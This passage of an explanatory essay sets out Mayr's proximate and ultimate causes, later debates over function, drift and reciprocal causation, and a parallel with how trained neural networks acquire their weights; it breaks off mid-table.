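# Proximate and ultimate causes in trained neural networks

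## Mayr's distinction and the vocabulary of network training

Biologists distinguish two kinds of cause when they explain an organism's behaviour. A proximate cause, such as a hormone or a drop in temperature, produces the behaviour in the present and explains how it happens. An ultimate cause, most often natural selection, produced the mechanism behind the behaviour in the past and explains why the organism has that mechanism. We can ask both questions about artificial neural networks, which acquire their abilities through training rather than from a programmer who writes them in. We can ask how a network computes its answers and why training led it to compute them that way.

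The biologist Ernst Mayr made the distinction famous in 1961 with an article in the journal *Science*, "Cause and Effect in Biology". His example was a bird. Why, he asked, did the warbler at his summer place in New Hampshire start flying south on the night of 25 August? He gave four causes and thought them equally legitimate:

- **Ecological.** The warbler eats insects and would starve if it tried to spend the winter in New Hampshire.
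- **Genetic.** In the course of its evolution the species acquired a genetic constitution that makes its members respond to certain stimuli by migrating. The screech owl in the next nest lacks that constitution and stays all year.
- **Intrinsic physiological.** The bird's readiness to migrate depends on day length, and the days had shortened past a certain point.
- **Extrinsic physiological.** A cold air mass with northerly winds passed over the area that day, and the fall in temperature set off a bird that was already prepared to leave.

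Mayr called the two physiological causes proximate. They are the immediate conditions of the flight, namely the state of the bird's body and its response to short days and cold air. He called the lack of winter food and the genetic disposition ultimate, because natural selection had built them into the bird over thousands of generations.

The ecological cause of the warbler's departure lies in earlier winters, when insects were scarce and the birds that stayed left fewer descendants. The coming winter's shortage cannot have moved the bird in August, because it had not happened yet and Mayr's account does not require the warbler to foresee it. Food shortage therefore explains the departure only through the mechanism it selected for. Mayr thought that almost every biological phenomenon has both proximate and ultimate causes, and that a biologist who knows only one set does not fully understand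 it.

The terms predate Mayr's article. Laland, Odling-Smee and colleagues (2012), in *More on how and why*, find the distinction in work by John Baker in 1938 and David Lack in 1954, and credit Mayr's article with its general acceptance. The word "ultimate" has caused trouble ever since, because some readers take it to mean "first cause" or "most important cause". In *Proximate and Ultimate Causations* (1993), Mayr traced the word to natural theology, where it had meant "caused by God", and said he now mostly wrote "evolutionary" instead. He also defined an ultimate cause more tightly, as one responsible for shaping the genetic program.

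### Functional and evolutionary biology

Mayr matched the two kinds of cause to two kinds of biologist. The functional biologist asks how something operates. Much like a physicist, she isolates an organ, a cell or a molecule and experiments on it, holding other variables steady, until she knows what it does. The evolutionary biologist asks why organisms have the features they have. Mayr meant "why" in the historical sense of "how come?", not "what for?", and the ambiguity later led to a separate dispute. *Proximate Versus Ultimate Causation and Evo-Devo* (Brown, 2020) illustrates the division with the horse's single-toed hoof. The functional biologist studies how the hoof grows in a foal and how it works in a gallop. The evolutionary biologist looks to the horse's ancestry to explain why the hoof has one toe. On the usual account, forebears with smaller side toes survived and reproduced at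 higher rates.

Mayr's distinction was partly a matter of professional politics. Molecular biology was booming after the discovery of the structure of DNA, and, as Brown recounts, evolutionary biology looked likely to lose its central place. Mayr was marking out a domain that biochemistry could not take over. This motive does not count against the distinction, but it helps to explain why he separated disciplines as well as questions.

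Mayr also thought the distinction would have prevented many disputes. His example came from the physiologist Jacques Loeb. Earlier writers had explained the growth of a tadpole's legs as an adaptation to life on land. Loeb objected that experiments by Gudernatsch had shown otherwise, because tadpoles fed thyroid gland grew legs even when they were far too young to live on land. Mayr thought Loeb and the earlier writers were answering different questions. The experiments show what triggers leg growth in a particular tadpole. They don't explain why there are animals in which the thyroid triggers leg growth at all, and adaptation to life on land may still be a good explanation for that. The experiments would refute the adaptive explanation only if it were a claim about what happens inside the individual tadpole.

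Mayr restated the distinction in terms of information, which was a new language in biology at the time. A fertilized egg carries a program in its DNA. Functional biologists study how that program is decoded in one organism, and evolutionary biologists study how such programs changed over generations.

Mayr also used the idea of a program to explain purpose in biology. A warbler setting off south, an insect choosing a host plant and an animal dodging a predator all seem to act towards an end. Mayr accepted that they act purposefully, because each has a program that produces the behaviour, and he compared them with a computer programmed to respond suitably to its inputs. He called this "a purely mechanistic purposiveness". Natural selection, by contrast, has no program or goal. It is a historical process that leaves behind the variants that did well. He therefore wanted to reserve "teleonomic",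 a word Colin Pittendrigh had coined a few years earlier, for systems that run on a program, and to stop biologists from using "teleological" for both these systems and the supposed design in evolution.

A bird needs very little to act purposefully in this sense. *Neo-Darwinists and Neo-Aristotelians* (2016) concludes that Mayr's explanation succeeds even if the warbler has no goals, including the goal of reproducing. The fact that its ancestors migrated and left offspring is enough to explain why the warbler has the program, and the program explains its flight.

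How much such a program fixes in advance varies from species to species. A young cowbird is raised by foster parents, such as song sparrows, but it inherits a definite picture of its own kind. Once it can fend for itself, it seeks out other young cowbirds, though it has never seen one before. A gosling inherits only the capacity to acquire such a picture, which biologists call imprinting. After hatching, it accepts as its parent the first moving object it can follow, preferably one that makes calls. Mayr added that even an open program like this has built-in limits, since it determines what the animal can learn, at what age, and how long the memory lasts.

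A gosling that follows a person around a farmyard is a slightly awkward case for a scheme with two categories. Part of the explanation is an event shortly after it hatched. That event is over, so it is not acting on the gosling now as day length acts on the warbler, but it happened during one bird's life rather than in the evolution of geese. Mayr's definitions make it a proximate cause, because it is part of how one organism's program plays out.

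Proximate and ultimate explanations also differ in how far they support prediction. Mayr thought biochemists could predict with great accuracy most of the unit processes they study, and that nothing in biology was less predictable than the future course of evolution. A theory could explain an outcome well without having been able to predict it. He took an intermediate case from ecology. When two species of flour beetle are put together in sifted wheat flour, one always displaces the other. In hot, humid flour *Tribolium castaneum* won all 30 trials, and in cool, dry flour *Tribolium confusum* won all 20. At 29 °C and 70 per cent humidity, however, *castaneum* won 55 trials and *confusum* 11, although the starting conditions were as nearly identical as possible.

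### Tinbergen's four questions

In 1963 the ethologist Niko Tinbergen published a longer list of questions for his field, the biological study of behaviour. He took three from Julian Huxley, about causation, survival value and evolution, and added one about ontogeny, the development of the individual (Verhulst and Bolhuis, 2009, *Tinbergen's four questions and contemporary behavioral biology*). Most ethologists at the time worked on causation, but Tinbergen asked for "equal attention" to all four (quoted in Taborsky, 2014, *Tribute to Tinbergen*).

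The questions now usually come in two pairs. Nesse (2018), in *Tinbergen's four questions*, groups them in this way and uses fever as one of his examples:

| Tinbergen's term | Question | What an account of fever must cover | Later grouping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causation | What mechanism produces the trait? | How the body detects the relevant cues and adjusts its temperature | Proximate |
| Ontogeny | How does the trait develop in an individual? | How those mechanisms form as a person grows | Proximate |
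| Survival value | How does the trait affect fitness? | What advantage a capacity for fever gives | Ultimate |
| Evolution | From what did the trait evolve? | The ancestry of those mechanisms | Ultimate |

Nesse describes the four questions as Tinbergen's expansion of Mayr's two, a common account that is probably historically wrong. According to Laland and colleagues, Tinbergen left his questions ungrouped and did not refer to Mayr's dichotomy, and other students of animal behaviour joined the two schemes in the 1970s. Taborsky adds that Tinbergen had already separated ultimate from proximate causes in his 1951 textbook, so he did not need to get the idea from Mayr. *An "Eight Perspectives" framework to describe complex psychobehavioral phenomena* (2026) still presents the four questions as divided between a proximate and an ultimate level.

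Tinbergen called his classification "pragmatic rather than logical", and Taborsky agrees. Survival value helps drive evolution, so the questions about the two overlap. Ontogeny overlaps with the other three questions, because the way an animal develops has its own mechanisms, affects the animal's fitness, and has itself evolved. Taborsky would remove ontogeny from the list and treat it as a further dimension along which one can ask the other questions.

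For that reason, the table can mislead by placing ontogeny, or development, under "proximate", next to the day-to-day working of the finished animal. This does little harm in the gosling's case. It does more if one concludes, as Mayr did, that development has nothing to contribute to an ultimate explanation.

### Mayr's exclusion of development

In biology, development is the process that turns a fertilized egg into an adult. In a 1980 passage that Laland and colleagues quote, Mayr wrote that knowing the biochemistry of this process tells us "absolutely nothing" about the steps by which natural selection built up the genetic program. Ho and Saunders, two critics of standard evolutionary theory, had suggested that Darwinians ought to explain development. Mayr wrote in 1984 that this suggestion showed they were unaware of the difference between proximate and ultimate causation.

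Scholl and Pigliucci (2014), in *The proximate–ultimate distinction and evolutionary developmental biology*, point out that Mayr used the distinction between proximate and ultimate causes in 1961 to defend the study of whole organisms against molecular biology, and turned it against developmental biologists only in the 1980s.

The exclusion is also a separate claim from the distinction. The distinction is that "how does it work?" and "why does it have this mechanism?" are different questions whose answers do not compete. The exclusion is that facts about development never belong in the answer to the "why" question. One can consistently accept the distinction and reject the exclusion. For example, how a lock works and why locksmiths settled on that design are different questions, but the difficulty of cutting a certain part out of brass may belong in the answer to both.

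Laland and colleagues want biologists to move beyond Mayr's scheme, but they endorse his point that "how" and "why" answers complement each other, and they call it a mistake to think that the exclusion follows from it. Scholl and Pigliucci, who disagree with them about much else, also separate the exclusion from the distinction. They defend a "lean version" of the distinction, which leaves the exclusion out, and they argue that the exclusion needs an extra premise about the kind of variation that development supplies to selection, a premise that many developmental biologists dispute. Below, "Mayr's distinction" means the lean version unless the exclusion is mentioned by name.

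### Training a neural network

Mayr said in an interview with Web of Stories that living organisms always have two sets of causes, while inanimate matter has only one. A trained neural network does not fit either category comfortably, because it is inanimate but has a history that shaped what it does. Asking Mayr's two questions about a network requires knowing what it consists of and what training does to it.

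A neural network is a mathematical function containing a large number of adjustable numbers, its **weights**. A large language model, the kind of network behind a chatbot, has billions of them or more. The function works in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by its weights, adds up the results and applies some simple non-linear step. In symbols, a basic layer with input *x* computes

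*h* = σ(*Wx* + *b*)

where *W* is a grid of weights, *b* is a list of offsets (engineers usually count these among the weights as well), and σ is the non-linear step, which might for example replace every negative number with zero. The output *h* becomes the input of the next layer. People choose the arrangement of the layers, the **architecture**, before training begins.

A **forward pass** is one run of this computation from input to final output. It uses the weights but does not change them.

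At the start the weights are more or less random and the outputs are useless. Training changes the weights so as to improve some quantity, the **training objective**. Often this is a **loss**, a number that measures how far the network's outputs fall from the desired ones on a set of examples, and that training tries to lower. The standard method is **gradient descent**. The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry for each weight, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Gradient descent moves every weight a small way in the opposite direction:

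θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇L(θₜ)

Here θₜ stands for all the weights after *t* steps, L for the loss, ∇L for its gradient, and η for the learning rate, a small positive number that sets the size of the step. In practice, engineers estimate the gradient from a small batch of examples at each step, and most use a refinement of the rule. The **optimizer** is the procedure that carries out the updates.

A network with a single weight illustrates the rule. Let the output be *w* times the input, let the only training example be an input of 2 with a desired output of 6, and let the loss be the square of the error. Start with *w* = 1. The output is 2, the error is −4 and the loss is 16. The slope of the loss at this point is 2 × (−4) × 2 = −16, so with a learning rate of 0.1 the weight rises by 1.6, to 2.6. The output is now 5.2 and the loss has dropped to 0.64. A second step takes the weight to 2.92 and the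 loss to about 0.026. Further steps bring the weight as close to 3 as one likes. The procedure approaches 3 through a series of corrections, each using only the slope at the current weight, without anyone having entered that value.

Large language models get most of their training in a first stage called **pretraining**. Software cuts a huge body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network has to predict each token from the ones before it. Its output is a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The loss is the average, over a text of *T* tokens, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that actually came next:

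L(θ) = −(1/*T*) Σₜ log *p*_θ(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁)

The actual next token adds about 0.69 to the sum if the network gave it a probability of one half, and about 4.6 if the network gave it a probability of one in a hundred. The correct next token is already in the text, so nobody has to label the data, which is a large part of why the method works at such a scale.

**Reinforcement learning** usually comes afterwards. The network produces an output of its own, say a solution to a programming problem, and a grader scores it. The grader may be a person, a second network or an automatic test, and the score is the **reward**. Training then adjusts the weights to raise the average reward. In the simplest version, after the network has produced an output *y* with reward *R*(*y*), the update is

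θ ← θ + η *R*(*y*) ∇log *p*_θ(*y*)

The gradient in this formula points in the direction that makes *y* more probable. A high reward therefore moves the weights a large step towards producing *y* again, and a negative reward moves them away from it. The sign is plus because training now maximizes the objective. In pretraining the network predicts text that already exists, whereas here the grader scores what the network has just produced.

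Training produces a very long list of numbers but no explanation of how the network works. The **mechanism** of a trained network consists of its parts and the operations by which they turn an input into an output. A **circuit** is a set of those parts, with the connections between them, that carries out one identifiable piece of the computation. For instance, if a text contains "Ernst Mayr" and later "Ernst" again, a circuit in a language model can locate the earlier "Ernst", identify the token that followed it, and raise the probability of "Mayr". Researchers test a suspected circuit much as Mayr's functional biologist tests an organ. They disable some of its parts, or replace the activity in them with activity recorded on a different input, and see how the output changes.

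In the proposed parallel, a trained network's weights and current input are the proximate causes of what it does, and the training that produced the weights is the ultimate cause.

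## Two meanings of an ultimate cause

Someone who asks why the warbler migrates, and is not asking about hormones or cold air, may want a history or a purpose. The historical answer is that the ancestors that migrated left more descendants. The answer about purpose is that flying south gets the bird to food. The two are easy to confuse here because getting to food gave the migrating ancestors their advantage.

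David Haig, an evolutionary biologist at Harvard, argued in *Proximate and ultimate causes* (2013) that biologists had come to do exactly that. He found that they used the same pair of terms for two separate contrasts, one between immediate and historical causes, and the other between explanations of mechanism and explanations of adaptive function. "Ultimate" can therefore mean "historical" or "functional", depending on the writer. Haig distinguishes two readings of "why", which he calls "how come?" and "what for?".

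For some traits, the question "how come?" has an answer but "what for?" does not. Through genetic drift, chance alone can change how common a gene variant is, especially in a small population. Suppose a storm carries six birds to an island and five happen to have pale feet. A few hundred generations later, every bird on the island may have pale feet, although pale feet never helped any of them. The storm and the luck of later generations explain how the feet came to be pale, but the paleness serves no purpose.

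### What Mayr meant by "why"

In 1961 Mayr took an ultimate cause to answer the historical question "how come?". By 1974 he wrote that a causal analysis must ask why a feature exists, by which he meant asking about "its function and role" in the organism's life. But in 1993 he again rejected the functional reading. The biologist Richard Francis had concluded that ultimate explanations are functional explanations, and Mayr called this considerable confusion. He added that the word "function" is misleading because biologists use it for both physiological processes and adaptive roles.

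Haig (2023), in *Femmes finales*, accepts that Mayr changed his position but holds that his followers caused most of the confusion by widely taking "ultimate" to mean adaptive function. The philosopher Samir Okasha (2020), in *Review of From Darwin to Derrida by David Haig*, finds Haig's case persuasive and writes that he had not previously seen that the followers misread Mayr. Laland and colleagues put more of the blame on Mayr, whom they have always read as meaning both history and function. They sort some of the later literature by how it interprets him, citing four authors or teams for history, three for function and two for both. Given the 1974 passage, it is hard to blame the confusion entirely on Mayr's readers.

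The functional reading is also much older. Haig traces the division of labour between "how?" and "why?" to the Oxford physiologist John Burdon Sanderson in the 1890s. Physiologists of that school had excluded final causes (Aristotle's term for what a thing is for) from their explanations. A biologist trained in that tradition would naturally take "why?" as a question about purpose, and many still do. Dickins, in a review of *Femmes finales*, remarks in passing that the "why" of a trait is, in modern terms, its function.

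Scholl and Pigliucci doubt that Mayr was contrasting past with present. They read him as contrasting two kinds of process, the workings of an organism and the evolutionary processes that produce them, and they note that natural selection still operates today. They are right about selection, but this makes little difference when explaining a mechanism that already exists, since only past selection can have shaped it.

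### Whether drift counts

The quarrel over the word becomes a quarrel about substance with the pale-footed birds. Does the storm give an ultimate explanation of their feet?

The philosopher André Ariew wants biologists to replace the term "ultimate explanation" with "evolutionary explanation". He includes drift, mutation, recombination and migration between populations in this category, as well as selection. As Scholl and Pigliucci report his view, the proper distinction is between causal explanations of individuals and statistical explanations of populations. For example, a physiologist studies how one warbler responds to shortening days, while an evolutionary biologist explains why a type of bird became more common over many generations, without following any particular bird. This distinction puts drift on the same side as selection, since both are changes in the make-up of a population.

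Andy Gardner, an evolutionary biologist, takes the opposite view. In *Ultimate explanations concern the adaptive rationale for organism design* (2013), he holds that proximate explanations concern adaptive mechanism and ultimate explanations concern adaptive rationale, the reason why a design is a good one. If Mayr is read literally, drift could serve as an ultimate explanation, which Gardner considers an unfortunate consequence. His case rests partly on mathematical work by Alan Grafen that formally links selection to design. It indicates that selection leads organisms to act as if they were maximizing their inclusive fitness, roughly their success in passing on their genes through their own offspring and through relatives they help. Laland and colleagues accept this result. Gardner also makes a practical argument in *The purpose of adaptation* (2017), that knowing what an adaptation is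 for helps biologists derive testable predictions. For instance, if fever is there to fight infection, suppressing it should tend to prolong infections.

That is a good reason to ask "what for?", but a weaker reason to call the question "ultimate". Scholl and Pigliucci accept that the dispute is partly about usage, but they prefer to count every evolutionary process as ultimate, including drift and developmental limits on variation, and to use research to determine which of them mattered in a given case. If "ultimate explanation" means adaptive rationale, a biologist who looks for the ultimate explanation of pale feet has already assumed that pale feet have a rationale.

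This is Laland and colleagues' main complaint. They argue that using one term for both function and history makes people more likely to credit every appearance of design to natural selection. They cite spandrels, the tapering triangular spaces that form wherever a dome is set on arches. The spandrels of St Mark's in Venice hold mosaics that fit them beautifully, but nobody put them there to hold mosaics. Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin used them in 1979 as a model for traits that look designed but arose as by-products.

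Gardner speaks of ultimate *explanations*, and Laland and colleagues suspect that he avoids "ultimate cause" because a trait's function is an effect of the trait, not a cause of it. They also noticed that the two commentaries defending the term "ultimate" against their criticism disagreed about what it covers. Gardner excluded drift, while Thomas Dickins and Robert Barton defined ultimate causation as the exposure of function and allowed it to cover neutral traits spread by drift.

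Haig proposes abandoning "ultimate cause" because the term is ambiguous. He also suspects that it "valorizes the evolutionary over the merely proximate". Laland and colleagues support the proposal and think that "mechanism", "function" and "evolutionary history" are sufficient. They are probably right that these terms are clearer, but "ultimate cause" is too well established to avoid. Below, it always means a historical cause, whether or not selection played any part, and "what for?" is treated as a separate question.

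### This bird rather than that one

When "ultimate" means historical, a historical account and a mechanistic account of the same flight do not compete. Scholl and Pigliucci explain why using contrastive questions, which ask why one thing happened *rather than* another. In their example, a shed burns down, which required both an arsonist's match and oxygen in the air. But only the match explains why this shed burned rather than the one next door, because both sheds had oxygen.

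Their lean version of Mayr's distinction assigns a different contrast to each kind of cause:

- **Proximate.** Why does this bird fly south, rather than an otherwise identical bird that lacks the same neural mechanism?
- **Ultimate.** Why do these birds fly south, rather than another population with a different history of natural selection?

The neural mechanism answers the proximate question because it is the only difference between the two birds. It doesn't help answer the ultimate question, which is why one whole population has the mechanism. Selection is an answer to that question, and drift would be the answer to the same kind of question about the island birds.

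Neither question is about why this particular warbler has the mechanism. *Natural Selection and Contrastive Explanation* (Witteveen, 2019) defends the view Elliott Sober developed in 1984, that natural selection can never explain that. Witteveen's analogy is a woman called Rose who only dates blue-eyed people. Her preference explains why all her partners have had blue eyes, but not why Thom, her current partner, has them, because he had them before she met him. In the same way, selection explains why a trait spread through a population, but only inheritance and development explain why a particular member has it.

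Bence Nanay objects that selection can help explain an individual's traits when resources are limited. Suppose a chick inherits a trait from its mother, who survived to breed only because rivals without the trait died. Their deaths then help explain why the chick has the trait. Witteveen replies that this changes the contrast, because if the mother had died young, the chick would never have hatched, rather than hatching without the trait. This reply to Nanay seems sound to me, but other critics of Sober's view question whether an organism must have had the parents it actually had.

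### Questions that are neither how nor why

Brett Calcott, a philosopher of biology, thinks that "how?" and "why?" leave something out, and he has called Mayr's distinction a false dichotomy. *Lineage explanations* (Calcott, 2009) describes a kind of account that lays out a series of working mechanisms, each differing from its neighbour by a minor modification. The eye is a familiar example. A flat patch of light-sensitive cells can tell light from dark. If the patch sinks into a cup, it also registers roughly where the light comes from. If the mouth of the cup narrows, a dim image forms, which a lens then sharpens.

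Biologists widely accept that evolution has to proceed by small steps, but for some organs it is hard to see what the steps could have been. The series shows that a route exists by comparing individuals, without regard to which of them left more offspring. Brown applies the idea to the horse's hoof, where a lineage explanation would trace the successive changes in development that lead from a three-toed foot to a single-toed one. She concludes that an explanation can be historical and still be about mechanisms in individuals, a combination that Mayr's scheme does not include.

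This counts against any version of the distinction that equates history with selection in populations, and Laland and colleagues agree that Mayr's scheme does not easily accommodate lineage explanations. The ultimate question leaves more room for them if it is read as "how come?". Mayr wrote in 1961 that evolutionary biologists study the reasons for the diversity of life and also "the pathway by which it has been achieved". A series of stages describes a pathway but doesn't explain why a population took it rather than staying where it was, so a complete history needs both the stages and whatever moved the population through them.

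### Present usefulness and past selection

The question "What for?" can itself be about what a trait does for its owner now or about what selection favoured it for. Sterelny and Griffiths (1999), in *Sex and Death*, give an example of each without the other. On their account, the human appendix evolved because it housed bacteria that helped distant ancestors digest cellulose, but it no longer adds to anyone's fitness. Reading is very useful in most modern societies, but it is probably a side effect of older cognitive abilities, which selection favoured for other reasons.

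Philosophers distinguish two concepts of function. A trait's selected-effect function is the effect that selection favoured it for, while its causal-role function is what it now contributes to the organism. Ron Amundson and George Lauder argued in 1994 that anatomists should work with causal roles, because past selection on a particular structure is virtually impossible to identify. Haig sees no need to choose between the concepts, as long as nobody denies that selection played a role in the origin of biological mechanisms.

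Haig also warns against looking for a trait's one original use. Gould and Elisabeth Vrba proposed in 1982 reserving "adaptation" for traits that still serve the use selection first shaped them for, and calling a trait with a newer use an "exaptation". Haig replies that today's structures are modified from earlier ones, themselves modified from still earlier ones, and that each was useful in its time, so every adaptation becomes an exaptation if traced back far enough. Selection also keeps removing harmful new variants of a trait long after the trait has spread, so it can maintain a trait for one effect after establishing it for another.

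The same distinction applies to the parts of a neural network. If researchers set a component's output to zero and the loss rises, the network now depends on that component. This doesn't establish that training favoured the component for that effect, as a very small network can show.

Suppose the network has one internal unit, which multiplies the input by 0.5. That number was drawn at random and frozen, so training cannot change it. A trainable weight *w* then multiplies the unit's result to give the output. As before, the only training example is an input of 2 with a desired output of 6, and the loss is the squared error. The unit outputs 1, so training brings *w* to 6 and the loss to zero. Deleting the unit drops the output to 0 and raises the loss to 36. The unit is indispensable, but training did not select it for anything, because its multiplier was random and training only fitted *w*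 to its output.

Engineers seldom freeze units in this way, but an ordinary network can come close to the same situation if some units' weights stay near their random starting values while later layers learn to use those units. Once the later layers depend on such a unit, training tends to correct changes that spoil it, much as selection maintains a trait it did not originally build. Other weights may have a history that resembles drift. If a weight makes almost no difference to the average loss, the random grouping of examples into batches can push it back and forth throughout training, so its final value has a "how come?" explanation but no "what for?" explanation.

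Deletion can also mislead in the other direction. A component may have lowered the loss early in training and then been made redundant by a better one, so deleting it at the end changes nothing, as with the appendix. The loss can also stay flat because a second component does the same thing and compensates for the missing one. To find out what training favoured a component for, a researcher needs evidence from the training run, such as checkpoints (copies of the weights saved at different points). These can show when the component formed and whether the loss fell because of what it was then doing.

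## Reciprocal causation and developmental bias in the dispute among biologists

Mayr's warbler suits his scheme unusually well. Laland and colleagues give four features of bird migration that make it fit:

1. Migration clearly evolved, and it has a selective explanation.
2. It has a clear baseline. The ancestors of today's migrants probably stayed put, so biologists know what migration replaced.
3. Its environment is independent of it. Birds migrate in response to the seasons, and migrating does not change the seasons.
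4. Its physiology is intelligible without its selection history. A researcher can find out how shortening days prepare a bird for departure without knowing which selection pressures favoured that response.

When all four features hold, causation runs from the environment to the bird, and we can explain how the bird changed without explaining the seasons. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith calls this style of explanation "externalist" because it explains an organism's adaptations by properties of its surroundings. None of the four features is specific to birds, so we can look for them in any mechanism with a history, including a trained network.

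The third feature has a simple mathematical form, which goes back to the geneticist Richard Lewontin. Let *O* stand for the state of the organisms and *E* for the state of their environment. If the environment shapes the organisms but otherwise goes its own way, then

d*O*/d*t* = f(*O*, *E*) and d*E*/d*t* = g(*E*)

In the model that Lewontin revised, the organisms' rate of change depends on both the organisms (*O*) and their environment (*E*), while the environment's rate of change depends only on *E*. He replaced the environment's equation with d*E*/d*t* = g(*O*, *E*), because organisms also alter the environment that selects them.

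Fifty years after Mayr's article, Laland, Sterelny and colleagues (2011), in *Cause and Effect in Biology Revisited*, asked whether his dichotomy was still useful. They think biology needs a concept of reciprocal causation, in which A causes B and B later causes A.

### Peacocks, earthworms and teeth

A peacock's tail evolved because peahens preferred certain tails, and the preference was evolving too. *On Reciprocal Causation in the Evolutionary Process* (Svensson, 2017) describes the classical model of how a trait and a preference can drive each other. Suppose males differ genetically in tail length, and hens in how much they like long tails. Hens that like long tails mate with long-tailed males, and their chicks tend to inherit the genes for both, so the two sets of genes come to occur together more often than by chance. Hens that give long-tailed males more offspring then also spread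 the genes for their own preference. If the association is strong enough, the process runs away. As the preference becomes more common, a long tail brings a larger advantage, which spreads the preference further.

The third feature is missing here, since the evolution of the tail changes the preferences that select it. The second is also doubtful, because the loop could have begun with a mutation that affected tails, a new environment that changed what hens responded to, or an older bias in the hens' senses.

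Laland and colleagues also use the peacock's tail to argue against Mayr's exclusion of development. A peahen's experiences as she grows up affect her choice of mate. Her preference is a proximate cause of that choice, and the choices of many peahens are the selection that shapes the tails. A full explanation of the tails therefore includes how peahens develop.

Earthworms alter a nonliving environment. They change the structure and chemistry of the soil, which in turn affects how useful their water-balance organs are. If worked soil keeps water within easy reach, for instance, a worm gains less from organs that conserve water. Selection by the soil explains the worms' adaptations, but earlier worms shaped that soil. Biologists use the term **niche construction** when organisms modify their surroundings and so modify the selection that acts on them or their descendants. They call the modified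 surroundings that descendants receive an **ecological inheritance**. *Multiple routes to adaptation* points out that a present-day earthworm inherits both a genetic propensity to process soil and soil that its ancestors have already processed, and that the propensity works as an adaptation only because of that soil.

A defender of Mayr could reply that selection built the propensity, so everything still leads back to selection. Advocates of niche construction answer that organisms also change their surroundings through by-products and learned habits, which genes do not fully determine. Their best examples are human ones, such as farming and cooking, which changed what people ate without a gene for farming having to spread first. Laland and colleagues cite evidence that the new diets then selected for gene variants that help to digest starch.

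Mammal teeth illustrate a different problem, which can arise even when the environment is completely independent of the organisms. The teeth in a jaw share some of the machinery that regulates their growth, so a change in that machinery tends to affect several of them together. This allows variation only in certain directions, and Laland and colleagues report that it largely explains the patterns of evolutionary change in mammalian dentition. This is an example of **developmental bias**, in which the way organisms develop makes some variants more likely to arise than others, before selection acts on any of them. Part of the reason mammals have these arrangements of teeth rather than others is that the others seldom arose, so the first feature, a selective explanation, is present but incomplete.

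The fourth feature still holds in all three examples. A physiologist can study how a hen's eye and brain respond to a tail, or how a tooth forms, without knowing how either mechanism evolved.

### Unrolling the loop

In *Reciprocal causation and the proximate–ultimate distinction*, Dickins and Barton (2013) reply that these cases need no new concept of causation. The hens' preferences in one generation affect the tails of the next, and those tails affect the preferences of the generation after that. If we write the generations out in order, each cause comes before its effect, so the causation is not circular. The causal chain is longer than the warbler's but involves the same kind of causation.

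They also argue that only distinct things can interact, so critics who describe proximate and ultimate causes as interacting rely on the distinction they attack.

Vromen (2017), in *Ultimate and proximate explanations of strong reciprocity*, reports another argument from this camp, that a biologist may take the conditions for selection as given even if earlier organisms created them. An ultimate explanation of a worm's organs can start from the soil that earlier worms altered and leave out how they altered it, much as Mayr started from the seasons.

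A practical worry motivates the camp's arguments. Scott-Phillips, Dickins and West (2011), in *Evolutionary Theory and the Ultimate–Proximate Distinction in the Human Behavioral Sciences*, think that researchers on human behaviour have wasted effort by confusing proximate and ultimate explanations. Cooperation is one of their three areas of concern, and the dispute about it shows why the unrolling matters.

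In a public goods experiment, each player can pay into a common pool or keep the money and live off the others' payments. Contributions normally decline over repeated rounds. Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter let players pay to punish those who had not contributed. About 84 per cent of players punished someone at least once, although they gained nothing material by it, and contributions rose over time. Economists use the term "strong reciprocity" for the disposition to reward cooperators and punish cheats at one's own expense. Later researchers proposed, with support from brain scans, that people punish because they find it satisfying. Stuart West and his co-authors objected that this doesn't answer the ultimate question of why evolution produced a nervous system that rewards punishing.

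Laland and colleagues think social norms may partly answer the ultimate question of why people cooperate. Where a society rewards cooperators and punishes people who break its norms, those norms create selection for cooperative tendencies. The norms then help explain how the tendencies evolved as well as how they work now.

Vromen thinks both sides misread the research on strong reciprocity. The researchers treat strong reciprocity as a proximate cause and build separate evolutionary models to explain its origin. In several of these models, social norms first evolve culturally and then change the conditions under which genes spread. This is a sequence, as Dickins and Barton say, and describing it presupposes Mayr's distinction.

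Vromen nevertheless rejects the ban on mentioning proximate mechanisms in ultimate explanations. An explanation may start from existing norms, but it may also start earlier. If those norms came mostly from cultural learning, leaving it out gives the false impression that genetic selection was mainly responsible. Vromen traces the confusion to three contrasts that Mayr conflated: between evolutionary processes and mechanisms inside organisms, between remote and nearby parts of a causal chain, and between two explanatory projects. Vromen would use "ultimate" and "proximate" only for the explanatory projects. Haig found a different ambiguity in "ultimate", with a similar effect.

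The unrolling argument is correct, but it proves less than it appears to. Laland and colleagues already use the word "subsequently" in their definition of reciprocal causation, and they accept that the arrows may operate in turn. A thermostat's loop also unrolls. The temperature at noon switches on the heating, which raises the temperature at five past, which switches the heating off. Every arrow points forward in time, but we could not explain the room's temperature that afternoon by the weather outside alone. Similarly, when we unroll the history of the peacock's tail, the hens' development still appears at every other step.

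Laland and colleagues write that reciprocal cases would "reduce to repeated bouts of unidirectional causation" if development never introduced anything new and never gave selection a direction. Each generation's behaviour would then follow from genes that earlier selection had favoured, and development would only pass on their effects. Whether development does more than that is an empirical question, and it can't be settled by unrolling reciprocal causation into a sequence of one-way steps.

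### Fast and slow links in opposite directions

Two variables can also cause each other at very different speeds. *Biological causal links on physiological and evolutionary time scales* (Karmon and Pilpel, 2016) begins with codons, the three-letter units in which a gene specifies a protein. Several codons can specify the same protein building block, but a cell translates some of them more efficiently than others, and genes with efficient codons tend to produce more protein.

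The physiological explanation is that efficient codons raise production within minutes or hours. The evolutionary explanation is that inefficient codons do more harm in a gene whose protein the cell needs in large amounts, so over millions of years selection replaces them more strongly there than in a gene the cell seldom uses. High production is then the ultimate cause of the efficient codons, which are themselves a proximate cause of high production.

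Karmon and Pilpel find the same pattern, or the possibility of it, in three other correlations:

| Correlation | Fast physiological link | Slow evolutionary link |
|---|---|---|
| Genes with a duplicate are often less essential | The duplicate compensates when the gene fails | Organisms tolerate extra copies of dispensable genes better, so those genes are likelier to stay duplicated |
| Tissues whose stem cells divide more have more cancer | Each division risks a harmful mutation | Tissues at high risk evolved rapid cell turnover to clear out damaged cells |
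| Obese and lean hosts carry different gut microbes | The microbes change the host's metabolism | The host's metabolism selects which microbes thrive |

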